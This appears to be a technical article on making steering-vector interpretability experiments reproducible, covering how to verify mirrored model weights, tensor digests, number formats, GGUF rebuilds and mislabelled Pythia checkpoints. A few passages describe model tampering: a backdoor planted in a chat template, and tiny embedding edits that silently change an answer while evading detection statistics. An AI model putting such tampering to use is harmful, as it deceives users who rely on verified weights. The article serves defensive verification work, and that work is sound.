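# Making Interpretability Experiments Reproducible: Verified Weights, Fingerprinted Splits, Bootstrap Intervals and Random-Direction Controls

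## What a steering experiment is and what it means to reproduce one

Interpretability research studies how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers read the numbers that the network computes between input and output, and in a steering experiment they also change them. The experimenter picks a behaviour, such as a language model's habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, and looks for a direction in the model's internal numbers that is associated with it. The experimenter then shifts the numbers along that direction while the model runs and counts how many answers change.

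The method is popular partly because it takes little time and computing power. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, report that making a steering vector took less than five minutes on a single graphics processor, with no retraining of the model. The results can also be fragile, because they depend on which copy of the model the experimenter loaded, how the computer rounded its sums, which questions were used for tuning and which for testing, and chance.

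### Activations and layers

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from other tokens and outputs vectors of the same length. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token that could come next.

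An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer and one token position. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses Meta's Llama 2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces 3,200 activations.

Steering assumes that some behaviours correspond to directions in this 4,096-dimensional space, so that moving an activation along the direction gives more of the behaviour and moving it the opposite way gives less. After reviewing the evidence, Braun concludes that the strong form of this assumption, that nearly every feature is a clean direction, is almost certainly false for models of this type. The weak form, that some features are close enough to a direction to be useful, has a good deal of support. Steering needs only the weak form, but nobody knows beforehand whether it holds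 for the behaviour in question.

### From contrast pairs to a steering vector

To find the direction, the experimenter writes contrast pairs, each made of two inputs that differ in the property of interest and, ideally, in nothing else. In one of Braun's pairs, the question is whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Both inputs contain the same question and options, but the positive input ends with the letter of the impatient choice and the negative input ends with the letter of the patient one. Subtracting one input's activation from the other's cancels most of what the inputs share, such as topic and phrasing.

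A single pair leaves a lot of debris behind. The letters "A" and "B" themselves produce different activations, for example, whatever they stand for. So Panickssery and colleagues average over hundreds of pairs. (The average removes the letter only if the target behaviour sits behind "A" about as often as behind "B", which is worth checking in anybody's data set.) With $n$ pairs, and $h(x)$ for the activation that input $x$ produces at the chosen layer and token position, the steering vector is

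$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h(x_i^{+}) - h(x_i^{-})\right]$$

where $x_i^{+}$ and $x_i^{-}$ are the positive and negative members of pair $i$. Regrouping the sum gives the mean of the positive activations minus the mean of the negative ones, hence the name "difference of means". In that form the inputs need not come in pairs at all. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) gives the general version, for a set $D_{+}$ of inputs that show the concept and a set $D_{-}$ of inputs that do not:

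$$v = \frac{1}{|D_{+}|}\sum_{x \in D_{+}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{-}|}\sum_{x \in D_{-}} h(x)$$

The two sets can even differ in size. But the vector will also include any other systematic difference between them, such as one in length or subject.

Applying the vector takes one addition. While the model runs, the experimenter replaces the activation $h$ at the chosen layer with

$$h' = h + c\,v$$

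where $c$ is the strength. A negative $c$ pushes the other way, and $c = 0$ is the unsteered model. The steering effect is the change in a behaviour score, on the same test items, between the run with the vector and the run without it.

These formulas don't specify which token positions receive the vector or how $v$ is scaled. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token position after the user's prompt. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes adding it only at the last token of the prompt. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, first divide the mean difference by its own length, so $c$ is the distance the activation moves. Braun leaves the mean difference as it is, so $c$ multiplies it. "Layer 13, strength 2" can therefore describe several different experiments, and a second team that guesses these details wrong will not reproduce the original one.

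Even the sign of the steering strength is less obvious than it looks. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* builds its vector from prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer, minus neutral versions of the same questions. The study tries both positive and negative strengths on a separate development set, without assuming that subtracting the vector makes the model resist the suggestion, as one would expect. It keeps the layer and signed strength that most improve the correct answer's score relative to the suggested wrong one.

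A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained on a model's activations to predict a property of the input or of the model's answer. It reads the activations without changing them, so a successful probe shows that they contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

### An invented example

The following experiment is invented, and its numbers stay fixed wherever it comes up again.

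An experimenter wants a vector that makes a model with 4,096-dimensional activations resist a user's wrong answer. She builds the vector from a construction set of 400 contrast pairs she has written, in which a user proposes a wrong answer to a factual question. The positive member of each pair ends with the correct answer and the negative member with the user's. She chooses the layer and the strength on other questions, the selection set. Then she measures the effect on a confirmation set of 200 questions, in all of which the user is wrong. She wrote these from 50 templates, and the four questions from each template share their wording but differ in the facts.

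Without steering the model answers 80 of the 200 correctly. With steering it answers 92 correctly.

| Invented example | Correct with steering | Wrong with steering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without steering | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Wrong without steering | 22 | 98 | 120 |
| Total | 92 | 108 | 200 |

The rise from 40% to 46% is 6 percentage points, or 12 questions, but the vector changed the outcome on 32 questions, improving 22 and worsening 10. Such mixed effects are not unusual. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven had a net positive effect, but the effect varied widely between items and was often the opposite of the one intended. Vectors from different prompt types also often pointed in different directions, and no type clearly did better than the rest.

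### Four things "reproducing it" can mean

Suppose the experimenter publishes her 6 points and another team sets out to reproduce them. What the team should do depends on how "reproduce" is defined. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, "replicability" for consistent results from studies that each collect their own data, and "generalizability" for results that hold in other contexts. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results other groups have confirmed, used "reproduced" and "replicated" the other way round until it swapped them in May 2020, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains. The two sets of definitions still match only loosely, because ACM's "replicated" requires a second group to build its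 own artifacts from scratch, while the National Academies' "replicability" requires new data. Since the definitions vary, it is safer to state what should come out the same.

| Aim | What should agree | Checks that serve it |
|---|---|---|
| The same files | Weights and data sets | Digests of the weight files; split fingerprints |
| The same numbers from those files | Activations, vector, the counts of 80 and 92 | Control of number format, software and hardware |
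| The same conclusion on new test items | Sign and rough size of the effect | Separate data sets; bootstrap interval; random-direction null |
| The same conclusion on another model | Sign and rough size of the effect | A full re-run from the published record, with a new vector |

A digest is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if any byte of the file changes. A split fingerprint is a digest of which items went into which data set. Researchers can compare these codes in minutes to check whether a reproduction uses the same files and data split as the original experiment.

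The National Academies say that in many cases one can expect a computational re-run to agree nearly bit for bit with the original, but language models on modern hardware often miss that standard. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, ran one prompt through a model in two number formats and compared the activations layer by layer. In the 32-bit format, their graphics hardware matched a reference run on the main processor, with a cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) of 1.000000 at every layer. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, the similarity fell as low as 0.9757, so they ran everything in 32 bits. Software updates can also make results harder to reproduce. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, left two model families out of one experiment because caching and tokenization had changed between versions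 of the Hugging Face software.

A reproduction on new test items should reach the same conclusion, even if the numbers differ somewhat. For example, the effect may not be exactly 6 points on 200 new questions. A bootstrap interval, computed by resampling the test data many times, indicates how much the effect could vary by chance. A random-direction null, the set of effects that random vectors produce under the same procedure, tests whether the effect is specific to this vector.

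Whether a conclusion survives can depend on how the experimenter scores the answers. Luo and colleagues tested steering against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, on three models with a newly built bank of 1,024 confirmation items. They scored each item by the margin between the answer scores, which is continuous, and by whether the model picked the right answer, which is the accuracy measure reported in the invented example. The margin result carried over in one of the three models, and the accuracy result carried over in none.

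Reproducing a steering experiment on another model is the most demanding case, because the old vector is usually useless there and the team has to repeat everything from the contrast pairs onward. Results so far are discouraging. Da Silva and colleagues tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. None of the three uses difference-of-means vectors, so their failures do not necessarily carry over to experiments that do. A method called DoLa, which contrasts a model's late and early layers to favour factual answers, gave substantial gains on the Llama 1 model on which it was originally shown to work. On every other model except Pythia, the gains were mostly insignificant, and a few models got slightly worse. Function vectors compress several worked examples of a task into one vector. With the original settings, in only a fifth of the combinations of model and task did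 they recover 90% of the performance that five worked examples give. A search over settings raised that to about half.

Which of two challenges sways a model more can differ between models. Aamir and Bin Adil challenged two small models after correct answers, without any steering. "Are you sure?" moved Qwen2.5-1.5B to a wrong answer in 49.7% of cases, and an emotional appeal did so in 37.7%. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 37.8% and 52.4%. A steering vector meant to reduce giving in would therefore start from a different weakness in each model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field still lacks principles for saying which parts of a claim about a model's internals should carry over to other models, and proposes some candidates. Until such principles have a track record, a result on one model should not be assumed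 to hold for others.

A team can meet some of these four aims without meeting the others. It can match every file and every digit and still repeat a mistake, because a badly designed test gives the same wrong figure every time. If its copy of the weights is slightly different, it can get different digits throughout and still confirm the conclusion.

### What could make the six points disappear

Suppose the second team follows the description and finds no rise. It makes sense to check the mundane explanations first. The team may have loaded different weights, either a quantised copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits, or a mirror, which is a copy uploaded by someone other than the developer. It may have used the right weights but different arithmetic. When two answers have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can decide between them, and each answer that changes moves accuracy by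 half a percentage point. The team may also have added the vector at different token positions or scaled it differently.

If none of that is to blame, the problem may be how the experimenter used her data. If some of the 50 templates also appear among the 400 contrast pairs, the vector may have picked up their wording, in which case the gain will vanish on questions worded differently. This kind of overlap can greatly inflate a score. Aamir and Bin Adil used 52 exchanges on 13 questions to build a probe for whether a model was about to give in. Tested on the same exchanges, the probe scored 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they held out whole questions and tested the probe only on those, the score dropped to 0.53.

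Choosing the layer on the test questions causes a similar problem. Panickssery and colleagues compared all layers on the same 50 held-out questions for each behaviour. This probably matters little for their largest effects, but it could matter a lot for sycophancy, where the effects were smaller. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.63 without steering, 0.56 with the sycophancy vector subtracted and 0.60 with it added, so adding the vector made the model slightly less sycophantic.

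A result can also be due to luck. Four questions from one template tend to succeed or fail together, so 200 questions from 50 templates hold less information than 200 unrelated ones. Aamir and Bin Adil nearly mistook chance for a real pattern. In a pilot, a model sometimes dropped its correct answer without offering another. All five cases came from the 24 exchanges in which the user claimed that everyone else disagreed, and none came from the other 72. The p-value was below .001, and there was a plausible explanation, since that script also asked the model to double-check. With more data on the same model, the pattern disappeared, and the 9 cases among 636 exchanges were spread over three of the four scripts.

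The last possibility is that the rise is real but the experimenter has misdescribed it. Perhaps almost any push of that size stops the model from agreeing, or perhaps the vector makes the model contradict the user whether the user is right or wrong. Luo and colleagues tested for the second effect with 64 facts, each in one version where the user is wrong and one where the user is right. In all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods, steering improved the score when the user was wrong, but in three of them it also lowered the score when the user was right. In the invented experiment the user is wrong in all 200 questions, so a vector that simply makes the model contradict the user could have produced the same 92 correct answers.

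## Checking that a third-party copy holds the original weights

The second team in the invented example has to load the model before it can test the steering vector, and the copy it finds may not come from the developer. Researchers get many open models from the Hugging Face Hub, a website where anyone can upload model files, but some developers restrict access to their models there. Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains that users must share their username and email address with a gated model's authors before they can access the files, and that the authors can ask for more information.

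Some applications for access fail. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, a user at the Harbin Institute of Technology asks Meta to reopen a rejected application to use its SAM 3 models for academic robotics research. In a 2025 forum thread, *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user had permission from Meta's website but not on the Hub. Someone replied that Meta's employees review requests manually, and suggested using another copy. Gating also hinders automated downloads. A user in *Access to gated repositories* who wanted to script the whole process learned that requests for gated data sets work only in a browser. Developers also sometimes delete or rename repositories, and a mirror may then be the only remaining source of the model.

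Most mirrors are probably accurate copies, but the uploader can change the number format, fine-tune the model slightly or upload the wrong version, and still keep the original name.

### Pin the commit

A Hub repository is, as Hugging Face describes it, a version-controlled folder based on Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to software. Each saved version is a commit with its own 40-character identifier. Most loading code asks for `main`, which is the name of a branch and simply means the latest commit, so the same line of code can fetch different files next month. Passing the commit identifier instead prevents this. (The Hub also offers Storage Buckets, which keep no versions. They have no commit to pin, and only digests can show whether the files have changed.)

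The commit identifier can't replace a digest, though, because Git computes it from the author, the date and the previous commit as well as the folder's contents. A perfect mirror therefore has a different commit identifier from the original. Even within one repository, correcting a typo in the description creates a new commit without changing the weights. Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* describes how the Hub's download software uses a local cache to avoid downloading an unchanged file again for another version.

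Listing digests without commits causes a different problem. *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (Thorstenson, 2026) uses language models trained on protein sequences to predict which parts of a protein touch. Before running a model, the code compares its files with stored SHA-256 digests and stops if they don't match. This is a good habit and takes little effort, but the paper's table of checkpoints gives repository names without commits. If one of the repositories changes, a reader's check will fail, and the reader will have to search the history for the right version. One of the nine models, ProGen2-xlarge, also comes from an individual's account instead of its developers', so a match shows only that the reader has the copy Thorstenson used, which may not be the developers' original.

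### Get a reference digest from the developer

A digest can verify a mirror only if the reference digest comes from a source other than the mirror. The Hugging Face command `hf cache verify` compares local files with the checksums on the Hub. According to a discussion of its design (Hugging Face, 2025), it lists the remote files for a version, finds any that are missing on either side, and then compares checksums file by file. If the second team downloads a mirror and checks it against the mirror's own repository, it learns only that the download arrived intact. To check that the mirror holds the original weights, it should put the mirror's files in an ordinary folder, which the command also accepts, and compare them with the official repository at a pinned commit.

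For large files, including nearly all weights, the Hub lists the SHA-256 digest of the contents. For small files, it lists the Git blob identifier, which is normally the SHA-1 digest of the contents preceded by a short prefix that includes the file's size. Running plain SHA-1 on `config.json` therefore gives a different digest even when the file is correct. Tools such as hfutils check local files against the Hub's records and handle both kinds of digest.

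An outsider may not be able to read these digests for a gated model. Hugging Face defines gating as a restriction on access to the model files, which leaves open whether the list of file names, sizes and digests stays public. The team can find out by requesting the official repository's file list, with file metadata, while logged out. If the response includes the SHA-256 digests, the team can check every large file in the mirror without access to the original. It should save the response with the date and the commit, since the owner could later remove the repository. If the Hub doesn't return the digests, a colleague with access can compute and send them, since each is only 64 characters long and reveals nothing useful about the weights.

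Without an official reference, the team has to rely on weaker evidence. It can compare mirrors from several uploaders. If the files match, accidental damage is unlikely, but the uploaders may all have copied the same altered file. A matching digest in another researcher's paper has the same limitation. If someone with access to the original weights has published a converted version, the team can convert the mirror in the same way and compare the results. None of these checks traces the file to the developer, so the team should identify its weights by mirror, commit and digest and say that it could not verify them.

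If the mirror's files match an official digest, they are the files the developer uploaded. The developer may still have uploaded the wrong weights, as happened with some checkpoints of Pythia, a family of models made for research.

### What MD5 and SHA-256 protect against

Some developers publish MD5 digests instead. Llama Stack, Meta's software for running its Llama models, includes a checker that reads MD5 digests from a file called `checklist.chk` in the model's folder. One comment in the code marks the check as "not for security purposes", and another mentions a planned switch to SHA-256.

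MD5 produces a 128-bit digest and SHA-256 produces a 256-bit digest. Either is long enough to detect accidental damage, such as from an interrupted download or a failing disk, because the chance that a randomly damaged file keeps its MD5 digest is about 1 in $3.4 \times 10^{38}$.

MD5 is weak against deliberate tampering because anyone with an ordinary computer can construct two different files with the same MD5 digest. An uploader could let others verify a harmless file and later replace it with a different one that has the same digest. This attack requires preparing both files together. Matching the digest of a file that somebody else has already published is much harder, and nobody is known to have a practical way of doing it, even for MD5. So if a mirror matches an MD5 digest that Meta computed from its own weights, that is still decent evidence that the mirror holds the original weights.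 SHA-256 has no known practical attack of either kind, so there is no reason to use MD5 for a new list of digests.

Neither function helps if the mirror supplies `checklist.chk` along with the weights. Someone who changes the weights can simply recompute the list.

### When the file digests differ, compare the tensors

If the digests match, the files are bit-for-bit identical and this part is done. If they don't, the weights may still be the same.

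Most repositories on the Hub now store weights as safetensors files. A tensor is an array of numbers, such as one layer's weight matrix. The file begins with 8 bytes that give the length of the header, followed by the header itself in JSON, a plain-text data format, and then the raw bytes of the tensors. The header lists each tensor's name, number format, shape, and start and end positions. For example, an entry could list `model.embed_tokens.weight` in bfloat16, with shape 32,000 × 4,096 and bytes 0 to 262,144,000, which is two bytes for each of its 131,072,000 numbers. The header can also contain notes under the name `__metadata__`.

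The file digest covers the header as well as the weights, so it can change when no weight has changed. Adding a note to the metadata or listing the tensors in another order changes the header. Large models are also split into files called shards, and an uploader who picks a different maximum shard size will distribute the same tensors over different files.

Tied embeddings are another common cause of mismatches. Many models use one matrix both to look up the vectors of input tokens and to score possible next tokens. Developers usually store it once, but a mirror may store it twice, with the second copy often named `lm_head.weight`. The comparison then shows one extra tensor, while all the others match. The team should check that the extra tensor equals the embedding byte for byte and that the configuration file still marks the two as tied. It is worse if the file stores the matrix once but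 the configuration marks the two as separate, because the loading software may fill the missing one with random numbers.

A short script can compare the two copies. It goes through all the shards in each copy, records each tensor's name, shape, number format and the SHA-256 digest of its bytes, and then matches the two lists by name. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, used similar tensor digests to compare quantised files. They left out the metadata because the quantisation program can write a file path from the user's computer into it. Another part of the study needed only the headers, so they downloaded 8 to 16 megabytes of each file instead of several gigabytes. Reading only the headers also works for safetensors, so a team can reject a mirror with the wrong shapes or number format before downloading the rest.

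The check should compare bytes rather than values, because an ordinary numerical comparison treats 0 and −0 as equal although their bytes differ, and treats an invalid number (NaN) as different from itself.

A team without access to the official files has no original tensors to compare with the mirror's. It can ask someone with access to run the script and share the list of tensor digests. It can also try to rebuild the official files by saving the mirror's tensors again with the usual shard size and metadata. If the rebuilt files match the official digests, the mirror holds the original weights. If they don't, the result is inconclusive, because the team may have guessed the layout wrong.

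A developer's own clean-up can change the digests too. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PDE-OBS*, trained 441 models to reconstruct or forecast physical quantities from partial measurements. Before releasing the checkpoints, they removed information that identified people and leftover training data, such as the states of the optimiser and random-number generator. This changed the files and their digests but left the parameters the same. They published a map from each original digest to the released one, so that a reader who finds an old digest in a training record can trace it to a released file. Readers have to take their word that the parameters are unchanged, because the original files are no longer available and the parameters can't be checked from the old file digests alone. If they had recorded tensor digests before the clean-up, readers could check this themselves.

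### How number formats change the bytes

Sometimes a copy's tensor names and shapes match the original's but its number format differs. A 32-bit floating-point number has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. The exponent bits determine the format's range, and the fraction bits determine its precision. Bfloat16 keeps all 8 exponent bits but has only 7 fraction bits. Float16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits, so it is more precise than bfloat16 but has a much smaller range.

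None of these formats can store 0.1 exactly. The closest values are 0.100000001 in 32-bit, 0.099975586 in float16 and 0.100097656 in bfloat16. The table shows the results of converting these stored values.

| Conversion | Value before → after | What the tensor comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 to 32-bit | 0.100097656 → 0.100097656 | Twice the bytes; the last 16 bits of every number are zero |
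| 32-bit to bfloat16 | 0.100000001 → 0.100097656 | Half the bytes; most values differ slightly |
| float16 to bfloat16 | 0.099975586 → 0.100097656 | Same size; most values differ slightly |
| bfloat16 to float16 | 0.100097656 → 0.100097656 | Same size but different bytes; values agree except for very small or very large ones |

Converting weights from bfloat16 to 32-bit appends 16 zero bits, so it is exact, and removing those bits restores the original. Converting from 32-bit to bfloat16 cuts the fraction from 23 bits to 7. Rounding to the nearest value changes a normal-sized weight by at most 1 part in 256, about 0.4%, and nobody can recover the lost bits. Converting from float16 to bfloat16 drops 3 fraction bits, with the same maximum error.

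A conversion from bfloat16 to float16 is easy to miss because it is exact for most weights and badly wrong for a few. Every bfloat16 value with a magnitude between $2^{-17}$ (about 0.0000076) and 65,280 survives unchanged. The next magnitude up, 65,536, overflows to infinity. Below $2^{-17}$, values start to lose bits, and at $2^{-25}$ or less they become zero. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of normally distributed weights with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.02, about 5,100 of the 16.8 million weights fall below $2^{-17}$, so at most 0.03% of them change. This probably doesn't matter for most purposes, but the matrix is no longer identical to the original.

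The team can check a converted mirror by converting the original to the mirror's format and comparing the bytes. If all the bytes match, the mirror holds the original weights after that conversion. Some programs cut off the extra bits instead of rounding to the nearest value. If the mirror was truncated and the team's copy was rounded, about half the weights will differ by the smallest possible step, so the team should try truncation before suspecting another cause.

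A number format can also hide an earlier conversion. If a mirror stores the weights in 32-bit format but the last 16 bits of every weight are zero, the weights were in bfloat16 at some point. That is harmless if the developer released them in bfloat16, but if the developer released 32-bit weights, the mirror has lost most of their precision. The loading software may convert the weights again in memory, so the experimenter should record the format both on disk and after loading.

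### Why similar outputs are not enough

Running both copies on a few prompts and comparing their answers can expose a completely wrong model, but it can't show that the weights are equal.

Liu and Tsai quantised the same model twice with different compiler settings, which gave two files with different weights. They measured perplexity, a standard score for how well a model predicts text, and got 10.750 for one and 10.744 for the other. The difference was about as large as its standard error of 0.005, so they couldn't tell the files apart by perplexity.

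They also showed that someone can change a particular answer with edits that are hard to notice. They made tiny changes to a single token's values in the embedding matrix, and on two of three test prompts the model's top answer switched to the one they had chosen. For instance, it completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of the statistics they had devised for detecting altered weights revealed the edits. Comparing outputs on other prompts could easily miss them too.

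Comparing activations is stricter than comparing answers, and it can help when the files are on somebody else's machine. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model using computers volunteered by outside contributors. Each computer downloaded the current weights in pieces, assembled them, and discarded them if their SHA-256 digest didn't match a reference from the training machines. The organisers couldn't trust contributors to use the right weights, so they also had each computer submit a compact code of the model's final activations, which a trusted machine then recomputed. They report that this check tolerates differences between graphics processors and reliably detects quantised models. Because it tolerates small differences, though, it can't rule out small changes to the weights, so a team with the files on its own disk is better off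 hashing them.

Differing outputs aren't conclusive either, because rounding during inference can change an answer even when the weights are the same.

### Compare the configuration, tokenizer and chat template

Two copies with equal tensors can still behave differently if their configuration files, tokenizers or chat templates differ. The configuration file contains settings such as the number of layers and the way the model encodes token positions. The tokenizer splits the text into tokens. The chat template wraps each message in markers showing whether it comes from the user or the model, and it may also add a default instruction at the top. Liu and Tsai point to recent work in which attackers planted a backdoor in the chat template and left the weights untouched.

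The mirror's template is more likely to differ by accident than by malice, but even an accidental difference can seriously affect a steering experiment. If the original experimenter adds her vector at the last token of the prompt and the mirror's template ends with an extra line break, a team using the mirror will add the vector at a different token. If the template inserts a default instruction, every activation after it changes. In either case, the team would be running a different experiment even though its weights match the original.

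These files are small, so the team can compare their Git blob identifiers with the official ones. When they differ, a text comparison shows whether the change matters. The team should also run all the experiment's prompts through both templates and tokenizers and compare the resulting token IDs. In the invented example, these prompts are the 400 contrast pairs, the selection set and the 200 confirmation questions. If every sequence matches, any difference in these two files doesn't affect this experiment. Some repositories also include program code that runs when the model loads, and the team should compare that too.

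### Rebuilding a converted or quantised copy

A quantised copy fails the tensor comparison even when it was made from the original weights, because quantisation changes the stored numbers. The best available check is to repeat the conversion from verified weights and compare the result with the published file. Liu and Tsai tested how well this works for GGUF, the file format used by llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers.

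In the GGUF formats they studied most, the program divides the weights into small blocks. It stores a scale for each block and a short code, often 4 bits, for each weight. Multiplying the code by the scale gives approximately the original weight. The program searches for the scale that keeps the block closest to the original. An importance matrix, which the publisher computes by running the model over a calibration text, can give some weights more influence in this search.

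Rebuilding such a file exactly requires detailed knowledge of how the publisher made it. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026 and found that none recorded the full set of inputs, including the compiler and processor settings, partly because GGUF has no field for those settings. Only 19 stated which release of llama.cpp the publisher had used. In 148 repositories, the source weights and any importance matrix were available, but this count is generous because it accepts the parent model's weights for a fine-tuned model. The count falls to 111 if it includes only repositories with a full-precision GGUF file.

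They then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories by one publisher, who discloses more than most. The table shows how many tensors in each rebuilt file matched the published file. "Recipe" means the number format of each tensor. Q4_K_M and Q8_0 are formats that use mostly 4-bit and 8-bit codes, respectively. The arm64 figures are for builds with the compiler option floating-point contraction turned off.

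| Published file | x86, from the description alone | x86, with the recipe | arm64, with the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q4_K_M | 260 of 335 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q4_K_M | 260 of 335 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q4_K_M | 341 of 441 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q4_K_M | 170 of 339 | 170 | 141 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q8_0 | 299 of 335 | 335 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q8_0 | 299 of 335 | 335 | 334 |
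| Qwen3.5-4B, Q8_0 | 393 of 441 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q8_0 | 339 of 339 | 339 | 339 |

The publisher's description was enough for only one file. With the recipe, Liu and Tsai exactly reproduced the tensors of seven of the eight files on x86 processors, which most PCs and servers use, and of five on arm64 processors, which recent Macs use.

The recipe matters because "Q4_K_M" is only the name of a preset. For the three Qwen3.5 models, the publisher had kept some tensors in 32-bit and given others more bits than the preset does. Luckily, the published file's header lists the format of every tensor, so anyone can copy the recipe from there. (For the Qwen2.5 model the preset was already right.)

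Floating-point contraction is a more obscure problem. To compute $a \cdot b + c$, a processor can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or do both in one step and round once. The results occasionally differ in the last digit. When two scales are almost equally good, that digit determines which one the program picks, and the codes for the whole block may change with it. The default build used the single step on arm64 but not on x86. For the 0.8-billion-parameter model's Q4_K_M file, the arm64 default matched 193 of 335 tensors even with the right recipe. With contraction turned off, all 335 matched.

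The remaining failures have other causes. The Qwen2.5-7B file came from an older release of llama.cpp, which is compiled to suit the exact processor it is built on, and none of the six builds that Liu and Tsai tried matched the publisher's. The two arm64 files with one wrong tensor contain all-zero blocks. The two kinds of processor store different codes for these blocks, so the bytes differ even though the weights are numerically equal.

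The importance matrix has to come from the publisher. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same model and calibration text, and none of its 186 entries matched exactly. The entries typically differed by about 5 parts in 100,000, but quantising with the recomputed matrix still changed 141 of the 335 tensors.

All of these tests start from the publisher's own full-precision GGUF file, so a team that wants to trace a quantised copy to the developer must also check the earlier conversion from safetensors. Liu and Tsai did this for one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They converted the developer's checkpoint, at a named commit, to float16 twice on a different machine from the publisher's, and both times got exactly the published file. A newer version of the converter produced the same tensors with different metadata. There is some reason to expect similar results elsewhere, since changing the number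 format treats each weight separately and involves no search whose result could depend on a rounding difference. But converters also rename and rearrange tensors, and for some architectures they do further calculations. A success with one small model doesn't show that those steps are equally reliable. If the checkpoint was in bfloat16, an exact match shows that the float16 file comes from it, but the smallest weights may still have changed in the conversion.

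A failed rebuild is weak evidence of tampering because honest builds can also differ. In one comparison, two honest builds disagreed on 0.22% of the weights, usually by a tiny amount. Liu and Tsai could tell such differences from random tampering when the tampering affected more than about 0.02% to 0.2% of the weights, depending on how much they knew about the publisher's build. Their statistics did not detect the targeted edit that made the model answer "hot". A successful rebuild doesn't rule out malicious source weights, because it would reproduce them faithfully.

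For an interpretability experiment, it is usually easier to avoid the problem by using a verified full-precision copy. If the hardware is too small for that, the experimenter can quantise the verified copy herself and publish the digest of the result with the program version, build settings, recipe and importance matrix. llama.cpp is deterministic on a single machine with a single build. Liu and Tsai ran each of 16 configurations ten times, and each configuration produced the same file every time.

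## Published checkpoints that were not what their labels said

The checks so far compare a copy with the developer's own files, so they can't find a mistake in those files. A second team that loads the same wrong file will confirm the wrong result. The Pythia models, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, had several such mistakes.

### Why studies of training need intermediate checkpoints

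EleutherAI's Pythia models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, according to the *pythia-6.9b* model card. For each size, EleutherAI trained a "standard" model on the Pile, an 825-GiB collection of mostly English text, and a "deduplicated" model on a deduplicated version of the Pile. Each model has 154 checkpoints: the untrained model at step 0, ten checkpoints from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Each checkpoint is a separate branch on the Hugging Face Hub, with a name such as `step3000`.

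Researchers use these checkpoints to find out when a model acquires an ability, by repeating one measurement on successive checkpoints and plotting it against the training step. Sometimes even a spacing of 1,000 steps is too coarse. For example, in *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, teys7007 retrained a 160-million-parameter model and saved it every 50 steps through part of early training. During that stretch the model does worse than chance at working out who receives something in a sentence, and it does worst at step 2,850.

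A study like this depends on each branch holding the checkpoint it is named for. If every branch held the final weights, the plot would be a flat line with no sign of a file error, and the researcher would probably conclude that the model had the ability from the start.

### Five generations of Pythia-2.8B

In *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, William Li (2026) wanted to test a suspicion that EleutherAI had trained `pythia-2.8b-deduped` on the wrong version of the Pile. Li planned to resume training from the step-0 checkpoint and first needed a sound copy of it. EleutherAI had published the 2.8-billion-parameter model in five generations of repositories, so Li compared them.

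| Generation | Repositories | Standard model | Deduplicated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `pythia-2.7b`, `pythia-2.7b-deduped` | No problem found | No problem found |
| 2 | `pythia-2.8b-v0`, `pythia-2.8b-deduped-v0` | Identical to generation 1 | Identical to generation 1 |
| 3 | `neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b`, `neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b-deduped` | Every checkpoint is a clone of the final one from generations 1 and 2 | Same fault |
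| 4 | `neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b-v1`, `neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b-deduped-v1` | All checkpoints are the same, and nearly equal to the final deduplicated one | No problem found |
| 5 | `pythia-2.8b`, `pythia-2.8b-deduped` | `model.safetensors` and `pytorch_model.bin` have the generation 4 fault; the sharded files are clones of the deduplicated model at the same step | No problem found |

(Li's text groups generation 3 with the two later ones as a separate training run, which is hard to square with the table, where its files are clones from the earlier run.)

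Most people use the fifth generation. In its standard repository, a revision could contain what was supposed to be the same model in several file formats, but with different weights. At `step1000`, the single safetensors file contained something close to a fully trained model, while the shards contained a model that really was at step 1,000 but came from the deduplicated run. Two teams could therefore name the same repository and branch and still have different weights, depending on which file their software loaded.

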